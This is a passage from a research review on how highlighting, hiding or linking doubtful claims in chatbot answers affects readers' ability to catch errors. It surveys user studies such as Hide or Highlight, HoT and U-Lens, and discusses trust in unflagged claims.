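Participants made significantly more correct judgments when the false text was removed or made vague than when it was highlighted. Do and Geyer report that none of the three versions differed significantly from plain text. But only 29 people saw the orange highlights and 27 saw plain text, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from these two groups' averages and spreads gives a 95% range for the effect of highlighting from 27 points worse to 3 points better. Highlighting probably didn't help much and may have made judgments worse.

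This is surprising because the highlights came straight from the human labels, so anyone who rejected every statement in orange and accepted the rest would have judged all four correctly. Participants who saw the orange highlights opened Wikipedia less often, though this difference wasn't significant either. Checking less wouldn't have made their judgments less accurate if they had followed the colours.

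Some participants may have taken the orange marks as a sign of importance, as in a textbook. When Do and Geyer interviewed six people about the design beforehand, interviewees recommended orange over yellow because orange suggests that something is wrong. Six interviews are too few to show that the later participants understood the color the same way. With more than two fifths of the facts marked, some participants may also have stopped paying attention to individual marks.

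They did seem to notice that the text had problems. They rated its correctness at 2.78 out of 5, the lowest of the five versions, compared with 3.15 for plain text. The difference wasn't significant, but it fits the idea that the highlights lowered people's opinion of the whole biography without helping them judge particular statements. Highlighting the correct text in blue did no better. It gave readers the same information, since everything without colour was wrong, but they made exactly as many right judgments as those who read plain text.

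Orange highlights also left trust almost unchanged, whereas trust rose with most of the coloured designs in "Highlight All the Phrases". Do and Geyer showed each version to a different group, so the order of the designs couldn't affect the ratings.

### Why hiding errors scored higher

Removing an error also changes the test. Suppose a participant has to judge the false statement that Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in 1962. A participant who saw the plain or highlighted text has just read this claim in the biography and has to reject it anyway. If the year was removed, the participant hasn't seen the claim and can reject it because the text doesn't say so.

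A participant who accepted every statement in the text and rejected any statement missing from it would judge all of them correctly in the version with the errors removed. With plain text, the same participant would accept every statement and get about half right if true and false statements were equally common. Higher scores after removal therefore don't show that people became better at recognising errors. The term "compliance" also fits poorly here, because people can't comply with a claim they were never shown.

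Hiding can still be useful, because readers are unlikely to repeat a false claim they never read. A fairer comparison would have participants write the biography, and would then count the false facts they included and the true facts they left out.

Do and Geyer make a broader case for hiding claims that are probably wrong instead of flagging them. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers don't say things they believe to be false. By that standard, it is odd for a chatbot to include claims it marks as probably wrong. They also cite Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), an experiment in which programmers wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes" and felt that it should not show them at all.

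Participants trusted the text significantly more, and rated it as significantly more correct, with either form of hiding than with the other three versions. The higher trust was justified because the researchers had removed the errors. Participants didn't rate the shortened or vague biographies as significantly less complete or coherent. Do and Geyer argue that trust matters because people may abandon a system they don't trust, even if it would help them.

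The main objection is that a real system can only estimate which facts are false. In an average biography from this experiment, the example detector from the discussion of thresholds, with 75% recall and a 12.5% false-alarm rate, would remove about 11 of the 15 false facts and 2 of the 19 true ones. About four false facts would remain, nearly a fifth of the facts left, and readers might trust them more because the system appeared to have removed the doubtful ones.

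As answers improve and contain fewer false claims, the same detector would delete more true claims for each false one, and eventually more true claims than false ones. A wrong flag takes some of the reader's time, but the reader can still see the claim and look it up. If the claim is deleted, the reader may not know what to search for.

The completeness ratings are also less reassuring than they seem. Do and Geyer deliberately chose obscure people, and participants rated their familiarity with them at 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they would rarely have noticed that an important fact was missing. Vague text is also less useful where precision matters. "A moderate dose" is safer than a wrong number of milligrams, but it doesn't tell a patient how much to take. The researchers also reviewed and corrected the vague wording by hand, which wouldn't be possible for every chatbot answer.

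Do and Geyer accept much of this. They say their findings don't apply to flawed or biased systems, or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. As a compromise, they suggest hiding doubtful details until readers move the mouse over the text, though only readers who think to look would find them.

### Better decisions with a search tool

The main evidence that highlights help comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose between two SUVs for a delivery business. The correct choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length.

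In the first of two experiments, some participants used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly. Each person made five choices, with up to ten searches for each. Those with the AI tool were faster and about as accurate when its information was correct. The last choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the vehicle with the most space look like the one with the least, and participants relied too much on the wrong figure.

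In the second experiment, which had hundreds of participants, a randomly chosen group saw colours that marked possibly incorrect information in the tool's answers. They spotted errors substantially more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other outcomes stayed the same. A 2023 preprint of the study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, reports the same result.

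According to Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, an entry in its collection of interface examples, the colours marked words to which the model had given a low probability. Such highlights often mark harmless choices of wording, but they plausibly worked here because the errors were in figures. Where a sentence needs a figure for cargo space, the main alternatives are other figures, so a low probability is more likely to mean that the model is unsure of the fact. A model that confuses two measurements of the same car should therefore give the figure a low probability.

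The task also made it easy to act on a highlight. Participants knew that two figures per car decided the choice, so if either was highlighted, the obvious next step was to search for it again. Readers of a biography with 34 facts have no such guide to which flagged facts to check. The result supports highlighting doubtful figures that a decision depends on, but it's weaker evidence for flags on a long answer read for general information. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with users.

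### Low probability against likely edits

The same kind of highlight had a different effect on programmers. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct short Python programs, all containing errors, written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The programmers worked with no highlights, with highlights on the code that Codex had given the lowest probability, or with highlights on the code that other programmers were most likely to change.

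Probability was a poor guide to where the errors were. In one example, the low-probability highlight marked the name of a function. Its probability was low because the model could have chosen many other names, not because it was wrong. The mistake was a 1 that should have been −1, and the likely-edit highlight marked the line that contained it. Fadeeva and colleagues made the same distinction for text, separating doubt about wording from doubt about facts.

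To find the likely edits, Vasconcelos and colleagues first asked nine other programmers to correct the code, with six people working on each task. Each piece of code's score was the share of the six who changed, deleted or disabled it, so a piece that four of them changed would score 67%.

Highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they found these highlights more useful. Highlighting low-probability code brought no benefit over code without highlights on a range of measures. Both kinds of highlight looked like signs of doubt, so the difference in results came from what each score predicted.

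The edit scores were unusually good, however, because they came from people who had already corrected the same three programs. A working product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest learning to predict them from the large records of edits that coding tools already collect. For factual answers, the closest equivalent is probably a score trained on claims that people have checked, since it also predicts what an informed person would change.

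Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, whereas readers of a biography have no similar test for a claim such as the year of Hodgkin's Nobel Prize. A good highlight therefore mainly saves programmers the time needed to find the mistake. The programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities and wanted the tool to explain why it had marked something.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

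Bo and colleagues tested low-probability highlights on tasks in which participants couldn't look anything up. They recruited 400 people online, 397 of whom passed the attention checks. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question before and after reading advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad, regardless of what GPT-4o would normally have said.

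About a quarter of the participants saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. Words with a probability below about 37% were strong red, and those between about 37% and 61% were pink. A second group saw plain advice with a standing reminder to verify it. A third read an argument that never stated its answer, and the remaining group saw only the plain advice.

The table gives the results for the logic questions. Over-reliance is a share of the bad advice, and under-reliance is a share of the good advice. The last two columns show discrimination (d′) and caution (c), calculated from these shares.

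| Advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Answer not stated | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlights significantly reduced over-reliance, by 18 points. Under-reliance rose by 14 points, which was not significant but is large enough to matter if real. The highlights barely changed how well people told good advice from bad. They mainly made people more cautious, shifting them from a tendency to accept advice to a slight tendency to reject it. Extra caution does little harm when half of the advice is bad, as it was here, but does more harm when an assistant is usually right.

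The reminder did better than the highlights, though it was the same sentence every time and didn't indicate which advice was wrong. It was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed. The result was barely significant (p = 0.04), came from one of many comparisons with no correction for their number, and didn't recur with the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning over time. Still, any test of claim flags should include a general warning as a comparison.

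For the jars, the result depends on what counts as following advice. Suppose someone guesses 300 chickpeas, is advised 500, and then guesses 450. They have moved three quarters of the way towards the advice. If moving more than halfway counts as reliance, highlights made almost no difference, with over-reliance going from 61% to 58% and under-reliance staying at 20%. If only adopting the advice almost completely counts, over-reliance fell from 32% to 23%, but under-reliance rose significantly, from 53% to 70%. The highlights seem to have made people reluctant to adopt the advice in full, even when it was good.

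The accuracy of people's final answers didn't differ significantly between versions of either task. People who saw highlights spent longer on the advice than those who saw it without them, and rated it less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, they were the only group whose confidence rose significantly more after wrong decisions than after right ones.

These results don't rule out that better flags would help. Advice on a logic question is usually wrong because the argument fails, and the probability of single words is a poor guide to that. Bo and colleagues also didn't tell participants how the system chose the highlighted words, and they acknowledge that highlighting words likely to be edited may work better. They deliberately left out factual questions because people either know the answers or don't. Their experiment therefore shows how people react to signs of doubt when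 they can't check a source, but readers who see a flagged claim often can check one.

### Links to the source

A highlight can also show where a statement comes from without indicating whether it is doubtful. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built an interface for medical notes that places a GPT-4 summary next to the doctor's original. The interface highlights phrases in the summary that are linked to the original in light blue. When a reader moves the mouse over one, it highlights the matching passage.

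One summary claimed that a doctor had ordered tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure. The linked passage said only that her high blood pressure was stable and that she should continue as before. The interface showed readers this passage but didn't label the claim as wrong. A phrase with no matching passage usually stayed uncoloured, which suggested that the note didn't support it.

Twenty people completed the experiment, most of them from a patient and family advisory council. Each answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors and four about notes whose summaries doctors had verified. They had links for half of the questions. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant ticked all the right options and no others, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

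| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers, verified summary | 75% | 90% |
| Average time, summary with errors | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The improvement on summaries with errors is the largest in any of these studies, and it's very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants gave 28 correct answers out of 40 with links and 5 out of 40 without. Their confidence didn't differ significantly, even though those without links got most answers wrong. The improvement on verified summaries was not significant.

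The task suited links very well. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote the questions so that a reader had to notice and resolve a conflict between the summary and the original note. The note was on the screen and typically ran to about 300 words, so the evidence was always easy to find, whereas an answer about Dorothy Hodgkin has no original to check it against.

The links were also imperfect. Doctors reviewed 159 and found 129 completely correct (81%), 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong link could make a false claim look supported.

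### Links that made wrong answers look right

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) found this risk even when the links are good. In HoT, short for Highlighted Chain of Thought, the user asks a question that contains all the necessary facts. The model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then reasons step by step and marks the same facts wherever it uses them. Matching colours connect the answer to the question.

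In an invented question, a baker makes 12 loaves a day for 5 days and sells each for £3. A model might multiply 12 by 5, get 70 instead of 60, and conclude that she earns £210. The colours would correctly link the 12, the 5 and the £3 to the question, but the faulty multiplication would have no highlight. Readers can easily mistake colours that show the model used the right facts for a sign that its answer is right.

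Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 63 students, who each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions as correct or incorrect, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72% | 55% |
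| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Students who saw highlights worked faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence that highlights improved students' judgment of correct answers. If the published spreads describe differences between students and the groups were about equal in size, the 95% range for the increase in wrong answers accepted is roughly 4 to 31 percentage points. The same calculation for judgment of correct answers gives a range from 7 points worse to 18 points better.

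Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. By their averages, the gain of 5.7 points on correct answers outweighs the loss of 17.4 points on wrong ones once more than about 75% of answers are correct, a rate many models exceed on easy questions. But this calculation gives equal weight to rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one. People usually check answers to catch mistakes, and these highlights made readers worse at catching them.

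Both interfaces linked generated text to something the reader could inspect, but the one for medical summaries helped people find errors, while the one for arithmetic and reading questions made them accept more. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. In the medical summaries, a link led from the false claim to the passage that contradicted it. In the arithmetic and reading questions, an answer could use every linked fact correctly and still contain a mistake in the reasoning that connected them. The patients also had to compare the texts to answer their questions, while the students could judge an answer after a quick look.

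This suggests that a link in a factual answer is useful when it leads to evidence about the claim itself. In the sentence about Hodgkin's insulin work, correct links for the prize and the structure of insulin could make the false "because" connecting them look better supported than it is.

### How close these tests come to claim flags

Of these experiments, only *Hide or Highlight* tested marks on single facts in long factual answers and measured whether people could tell true statements from false ones. It had about 30 people per version and used error-free flags. Mei and colleagues' work on U-Lens and Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment with medical answers, both from 2026, also concern longer answers. The other experiments below used code, short advice, product searches, summaries or worked solutions, so their results only partly apply to claim flags.

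| Study | Unit marked | Accuracy or basis of the marks | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do and Geyer | Single facts | Perfect by human labels | Judge statements from biographies | 66% right with errors highlighted, 78% with plain text (not significant) |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Words | Low model probability | Choose between two vehicles | More errors spotted and better decisions |
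| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Pieces of code | Low model probability | Correct short programs | No benefit |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Pieces of code | Edits by people who had corrected the same code | Correct short programs | Faster work and more targeted edits |
| Bo and colleagues | Words | Low model probability | Answer logic questions | Over-reliance down from 56% to 38%, under-reliance up from 34% to 48% (the rise not significant) |
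| Bo and colleagues | Words | Low model probability | Estimate the number of beans | Little change, or more under-reliance, depending on the definition |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | Phrases linked to a source | 81% of links completely correct | Answer questions about medical notes | Correct answers up from 12.5% to 70% when the summary had errors |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Facts linked to the question | Chosen by the model | Judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions | Wrong answers rejected down from 72% to 55% |

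## Where readers look, and what they believe about unflagged claims

A false claim without a flag can get past readers in two ways. They may skip it because the flags drew their attention elsewhere, or they may read it and believe it more readily because the system seems to have found nothing wrong with it. Addressing the first problem requires giving readers a reason to look at unflagged text, and addressing the second requires explaining what a missing flag means. The best evidence about where readers look comes from U-Lens, Mei and colleagues' interface for ranking doubtful passages in long answers.

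### What readers doubt without help

In the interviews that preceded U-Lens, each of the 12 participants read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, all written by the small open model Qwen3-8B. Most people in a pilot test recognised the topics but knew little about them.

Participants became suspicious of exact dates, numbers and names, but also of vague statements and passages packed with detail. One noticed that a text gave 1054 as the year of an observation and 1968 as the year of the first detection. Participants usually wanted to search the web for exact details and ask the model about vague statements. If a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely planned to check each claim. They preferred to have the model rewrite the passage, compare it with another model's answer, or ignore it.

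Several participants wanted less to look at. One suggested first showing the parts with a confidence below 30 or 40, and another wanted the system to filter the text before they checked anything. An interface that orders or filters text this way also influences which parts people never check.

### How U-Lens ranks passages

U-Lens highlights doubtful pieces of the answer and lists them in a side panel, with the highest scores at the top. Clicking on a piece opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. A piece can be a word or phrase, a sentence, a longer passage, or a relation between statements. For everything except relations, the score is

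S = 1 − σ(β₀ + β · x + γ)

where x is a list of six measurements, β contains their learned weights, β₀ is a constant, and γ adjusts for the type of piece. As before, σ gives a number between 0 and 1, here the estimated chance that the web supports the piece. Four of the measurements describe how unsure the model was while writing, such as the highest uncertainty of any token in the piece. The other two describe its length.

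Mei and colleagues fitted the formula on 120 answers and tested it on 30 others.

| Type of piece | Unsupported pieces | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 14% | 0.72 |
| Sentence | 25% | 0.65 |
| Longer passage | 47% | 0.75 |
| All three | 19% | 0.73 |

This accuracy is modest and close to the 0.71 that Obeso and colleagues measured for simple probability scores on long factual answers, although the two tests used different data.

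The scores are also hard to read as probabilities, because the fitting procedure gave supported and unsupported pieces equal total weight even though only about a fifth were unsupported. If the formula otherwise fits well, a score of 0.5 means about a 19% chance that the piece is unsupported, and a score of 0.8 means about 49%. This doesn't harm a ranking, but it could make a label such as "low support" sound worse than it should.

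### Five checks per answer

Mei and colleagues then asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to check two answers each, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler interface. The simpler interface used the same scoring formula as U-Lens to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants imagined they were preparing material to pass on to a teammate for a group assignment.

They had exactly five checks per answer. For each check, they chose a statement and either opened a Wikipedia page, asked one of two models, deferred judgment, or judged the statement from their own knowledge. They then recorded a verdict, and after the fifth check they wrote a note for the teammate.

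| | Sentence labels | U-Lens | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes | Yes |
| Time per check after choosing an action | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes | Yes |
| Checks spent on correct text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Correct judgments | 62.5% | 72.5% | No |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 | Yes |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 | Yes |

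The figures for checks can't be averages over 18 people, because five checks each could not produce 72.5% or an average of 1.75. They fit 16 people exactly, though Mei and colleagues don't mention excluding anyone. If there were 16, they made 80 checks with each interface. With U-Lens, they used 2 of those checks on correct text and made 58 correct judgments. With sentence labels, they used 28 on correct text and made 50 correct judgments.

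Participants using U-Lens nearly always checked text that contained an error, but they did not always confirm the error. Of their 80 checks, 78 concerned such text, so calling every checked statement wrong would have been correct 97.5% of the time. Participants were correct 72.5% of the time, so they failed to confirm at least 20 of the errors they checked. They may have deferred judgment in some of these cases.

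The counts also favour U-Lens more than the accuracy figures do. At most two of its 58 correct judgments could have been about correct text, so participants identified at least 56 errors with U-Lens, compared with at most 50 with sentence labels. The real gap was probably larger, because participants could have identified 50 errors with sentence labels only if they misjudged all 28 correct statements.

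The experiment had no condition without flags, so it can't show whether either interface is better than plain text. It also can't show which part of U-Lens helped, because U-Lens marked smaller pieces of text, ranked them, explained why they were uncertain and suggested what to do, and these features were tested together. The ranking seems to have mattered, since 16 of the 18 participants said they used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first. The suggestions mattered less, as participants chose the recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks.

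### Whether so few wasted checks would carry over

Only 2 wasted checks in 80 is surprisingly good for a score with an AUROC of 0.73. Mei and colleagues fitted and tested the formula on answers with about 47 scored pieces each. If readers checked the five highest-scoring pieces in such an answer, and the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, about half of those pieces would be unsupported. Readers would then waste two or three checks, while participants wasted 0.13 on average.

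The choice of answers probably explains part of the difference. Mei and colleagues generated 150 answers and selected 12, taking into account length, readability and the number of factual problems. They avoided answers that were nearly flawless or overwhelmingly wrong. This makes sense for an experiment about finding errors, but it excludes answers in which no check would find one. With sentence labels, 65% of checks landed on an error, although only 25% of the sentences in the formula's test data were unsupported, which also suggests that the selected answers contained many errors.

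Other explanations are possible. Participants could skip highlighted pieces that seemed fine to them, and the explanations on the cards may have helped them choose. A longer passage also counts as containing an error if any part of it is wrong. Mei and colleagues don't separately report how accurate the highlights were on the 12 selected answers, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

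The advantage over sentence labels may well hold for other answers, but the figure of 0.13 probably won't. If an answer from a stronger model contains no errors, U-Lens will still rank its pieces, and a reader who has to check five of them will waste that effort.

### Coloured quotes in a writing tool

U-Lens participants had to make their checks, but checking was optional in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-six creative professionals had 20 minutes with each of two versions of a writing tool to develop story ideas about climate change. The tool drew on 162 research documents to answer questions, and its answers included quotes with numbered links to the sources.

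One version showed the quotes as plain text. The other underlined every quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely its wording matched the source, and clicking a quote opened the document at the right place. This version also had a three-dimensional map of the documents, which few participants used.

| Average per person | Plain quotes | Coloured quotes | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
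| Trust in the tool (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Hovers over links or quotes | 3.5 | 21.4 | Yes |
| Sources opened | 1.8 | 2.6 | No |
| Sources viewed for less than 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Perceived ease of checking (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.38 | No |

Xu and colleagues interpret the hovers as more checking that participants weren't aware of doing. However, about 95% of the hovers in the coloured version were over the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers over the numbered links fell from about 90 in total to 30. A mouse can also rest on an underlined quote while someone reads it. The number of sources opened is a better sign of checking, and its rise was small enough to be chance.

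The colours seemed to affect where people looked. Among the 18 participants who hovered over both strong and weak matches, each weak match received 3.2 hovers on average and each strong match received 0.9. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it leaves out everyone who ignored the weak matches.

Of 1,340 quotes, 84 were marked yellow or red as a warning. Xu and colleagues found that 79 of these were faulty, mostly invented or attributed to the wrong source. They didn't review the green quotes in the same way, so the number of faulty quotes marked green is unknown. A green quote could also repeat a mistake in the source, and participants complained about outdated sources. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether participants noticed errors, so the higher trust could reflect either better judgment or reassurance from seeing so many green quotes.

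### Skipping unflagged text

The clearest evidence that readers skip unflagged text comes from interviews with U-Lens participants after the experiment. One said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". Another said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A third worried about overlooking errors in unmarked text, and a fourth worried about reading only the marked sentences.

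One participant said that, when not in a hurry, they would instead spend extra time searching the unmarked parts for anything important the system had missed. Time pressure may therefore determine whether flags narrow a reader's attention or lead the reader to check the unmarked text as well.

These comments come from a few people describing their own habits. The experiment measured how well participants handled the statements they chose to check, but not how many errors they left in the rest of the text. Participants could check only five statements, which also gave them a reason to ignore unmarked text.

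Skipping unflagged claims can be sensible when a reader has time to check only a few. In the 40-claim answer with 8 errors, 6 of the 10 flagged claims are false, but only 2 of the 30 unflagged ones are. A reader who checks five claims should expect to find three errors if the claims are flagged, but only a third of an error if they are unflagged.

Flags can also lead readers to errors they would otherwise miss. Thirteen of the 18 U-Lens participants said U-Lens had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, and one gave a birthplace as an example. Readers would not necessarily give every claim equal attention without flags, so the errors that flags cause them to miss have to be weighed against the errors that flags help them find.

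### Taking a missing flag as approval

Readers may also believe an unflagged claim more because it has no flag. This would resemble the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues described for news headlines in 2020. When only some headlines carry a warning, people may see the others as more accurate than they are.

Suppose a website puts warnings on some false headlines. Readers who assume that fact-checkers examined every headline may take a missing warning as a sign that a headline passed. But a missing warning is weak evidence if the fact-checkers examined only a few headlines. Readers usually can't tell how many were checked, so warnings could lower belief in the labelled headlines while raising belief in false ones that nobody has checked.

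A participant in the study of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacious arguments on web pages, said the highlights might lead people to assume that everything else was fine. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that when their claim detector, SPANUQ, highlights parts of an answer, readers may reasonably conclude that the rest has been checked, although it hasn't. They consider this most dangerous for errors that the model repeats in every sample, because those errors get the lowest doubt scores.

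Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond to statements that express no doubt. They showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities, with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer to each. Participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

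In further tests, new groups of 25 people saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. When the chatbot's expressed confidence matched its accuracy, people made the right choice in 97% of rounds. When it gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, they made the right choice in 76% of those 20 rounds. In the remaining 30, its expressed confidence was accurate again, but they made the right choice in only 86%. A false claim without a flag resembles a confident wrong answer, so readers who discover one may begin to doubt the flags too.

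### Why these studies don't measure belief in unflagged claims

To find out whether flags raise belief in unflagged claims, researchers would have to compare how readers judge the same unflagged claim when other claims in the answer are flagged and when the answer has no flags. None of the studies described so far reports this comparison.

Headlines are separate items, often from different publishers, while the claims in a chatbot's answer come from one model, so a flag on one claim could make readers suspicious of the whole answer and lower their belief in the unflagged claims. Readers in Do and Geyer's study rated biographies with orange highlights as less correct than plain ones, which hints at this effect, but the difference wasn't significant. It is not obvious which effect would be stronger.

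Zhou and colleagues used short answers without flags. Every participant in their first test saw plain, confident and doubtful openings. Because no group saw only plain openings, the test can't show whether seeing doubtful ones made people rely more on plain ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested their detector without readers, so their warning is a prediction. Do and Geyer had people judge statements from long answers, but their highlights marked every false fact, so no false claim was left unflagged. Xu and colleagues coloured every quote. The closest hint may come from the survey by Leiser and colleagues, where people were less critical of HILL's statements than of ChatGPT's, but they were rating the system as a whole.

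Researchers are still testing new designs of factuality indicators for chatbots, as in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). An experiment on unflagged claims could plant a few false claims in a long answer and show it to three groups. One group would see no flags, another would see flags only on other claims, and a third would see those same flags with an explanation that unflagged claims may also be wrong. Readers would then rate how likely each planted claim is to be true and say whether they remember reading it. Those who skipped a claim would often not remember it, while those who took the missing flag as approval would remember it and rate it as more likely to be true than the group without flags did.

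### When extra trust is justified

A rise in trust would not by itself be a mistake. If a detector works at all, an unflagged claim really is more likely to be true than a claim in an answer that nobody has scored. The chance that an unflagged claim is false is

(1 − r) × b / [(1 − r) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b)]

with r, f and b as in the formula for precision (recall, false-alarm rate and the share of claims that are false). For the example detector, this gives the following chances that a claim is true:

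| | 8 of 40 claims false | 2 of 40 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim, before flags | 80% | 95% |
| Flagged claim | 40% | 76% |
| Unflagged claim | 93% | 98.5% |

In the first answer, a reader whose confidence in an unflagged claim rises from 80% to 93% has understood the flags correctly, while one whose confidence rises to 99% trusts the claim too much. In the second answer, confidence of almost 99% would be justified.

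Real data show a similar change. Of the claims that people checked for Zhang and colleagues, 18.6% were false, but the share fell to 8.6% among claims that at least half of the relevant samples supported. If an interface flagged the other claims, a reader's confidence in an unflagged claim could reasonably rise from about 81% to 91%.

If readers believe more false unflagged claims, that does not by itself show that they trust unflagged claims too much. In an answer with 28 true unflagged claims and 2 false ones, the flags can't help readers tell the two kinds apart, so more trust raises acceptance of both. If acceptance of each kind rises by 10 percentage points, readers accept 2.8 more true claims and 0.2 more false ones. The net effect is good unless accepting a false claim does more than 14 times as much harm as accepting a true one does good.

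The same reasoning applies to leaving a claim unchecked. Suppose that checking a claim takes one minute and always shows whether it is true. If an unflagged claim has a 6.7% chance of being false, checking it is worthwhile when missing an error would be worse than losing 15 minutes. Before the flags were added, the chance was 20% and the threshold was five minutes. By this standard, it is probably fine to leave an unflagged detail in a film biography unchecked, but not an unflagged drug dose.

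These averages can mislead for particular kinds of claim. Suppose the detector never catches misconceptions that the model repeats in every sample, and that 20% of the claims on some topic are such misconceptions. If true claims still have a 12.5% chance of being flagged, the chance that a claim on this topic is false rises from 20% to 22% when it has no flag. Readers would then have reason to trust an unflagged claim slightly less. A claim that the splitter missed also has no flag, but the detector never scored it, so the missing flag is no reason to trust it more.

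### Possible remedies

*Iffy-Or-Not* suggests letting people read the text before any highlights appear. Readers might then skip fewer unflagged claims, because they wouldn't yet know where the flags were. But they may also form beliefs during that first reading and then resist correction. Mei and colleagues suggest letting readers switch between checking the marked parts and reviewing the full answer, though this may not help those in a hurry.

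Colouring every claim spares readers from guessing what a missing mark means, and participants in the experiments by Do and colleagues liked it. However, it makes explicit the approval that readers might otherwise only infer from a missing mark. With the example detector, 2 of the 30 claims coloured green would be false. An interface that coloured every claim would need a scale that doesn't make low doubt look like proof.

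Nguyen and colleagues tried a related idea for HoT, whose highlights had made students accept more wrong answers. They had a second model rate its confidence in each highlight, so that an interface could make doubtful highlights paler. Low ratings were more common in wrong answers than in correct ones (13.8% against 6.0%). But 73% of the highlights in wrong answers received a high rating, compared with 79% in correct answers, so most would not become paler. Nguyen and colleagues have not reported testing this version with readers.

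A "not checked" label would suit claims that the system never scored, such as the ambiguous sentences that Claimify discards. On claims with low doubt scores, it would hide the fact that they are more likely to be true. "No doubt detected, not verified" would be more accurate for these if the score came from the model's own signals. Repeating that label on 30 claims would clutter the page, so a designer might explain it once above the answer and mark only the claims that have no score. Readers may stop noticing a fixed explanation, as Bo and colleagues expect will happen with their reminder to verify.

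An interface could also state how often unflagged claims are wrong. The statement "The system misses a quarter of false claims" is true of the example detector, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a quarter of unflagged claims are false. "About 2 in 30 unflagged claims are wrong" is clearer, but it holds only for answers with the same share of false claims as the one used to calculate it. In the answer with 2 false claims, the rate would be about 1 in 68.

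For answers with a known error rate, the most promising remedy seems to be stating how often unflagged claims are wrong, because readers can then judge how much extra trust is justified. To produce this figure, a developer would need people to check a sample of unflagged claims from answers like those users will read. Xu and colleagues reviewed only the flagged claims (the yellow and red quotes), which measures the precision of the flags but not the errors that remain.

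## Judging the reliability of the whole answer

Suppose an answer contains 40 claims and each has a 98% chance of being true. No sensible threshold would put a flag on any of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 claims are true is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

so the answer probably contains at least one error, although no single claim looks doubtful. The expected number of false claims is only 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. Someone who wants the gist can live with that, while someone who plans to print the text unchanged probably can't.

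### Errors that come together

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once. Suppose this happens in one answer out of ten and makes 8 of its 40 claims false, while the other nine answers contain no errors. On average, 98% of claims are still correct, but now 90% of the answers are free of errors.

If an answer contains forty claims, each scored at 98%, the chance that the whole answer is correct could be anywhere from 20% to 98%. It is 20% if no answer ever contains more than one error, and 98% if all the errors fall in the same few answers. The claim scores don't show which of these is closer to the truth, so a developer would have to check complete answers and count how many have no false claims.

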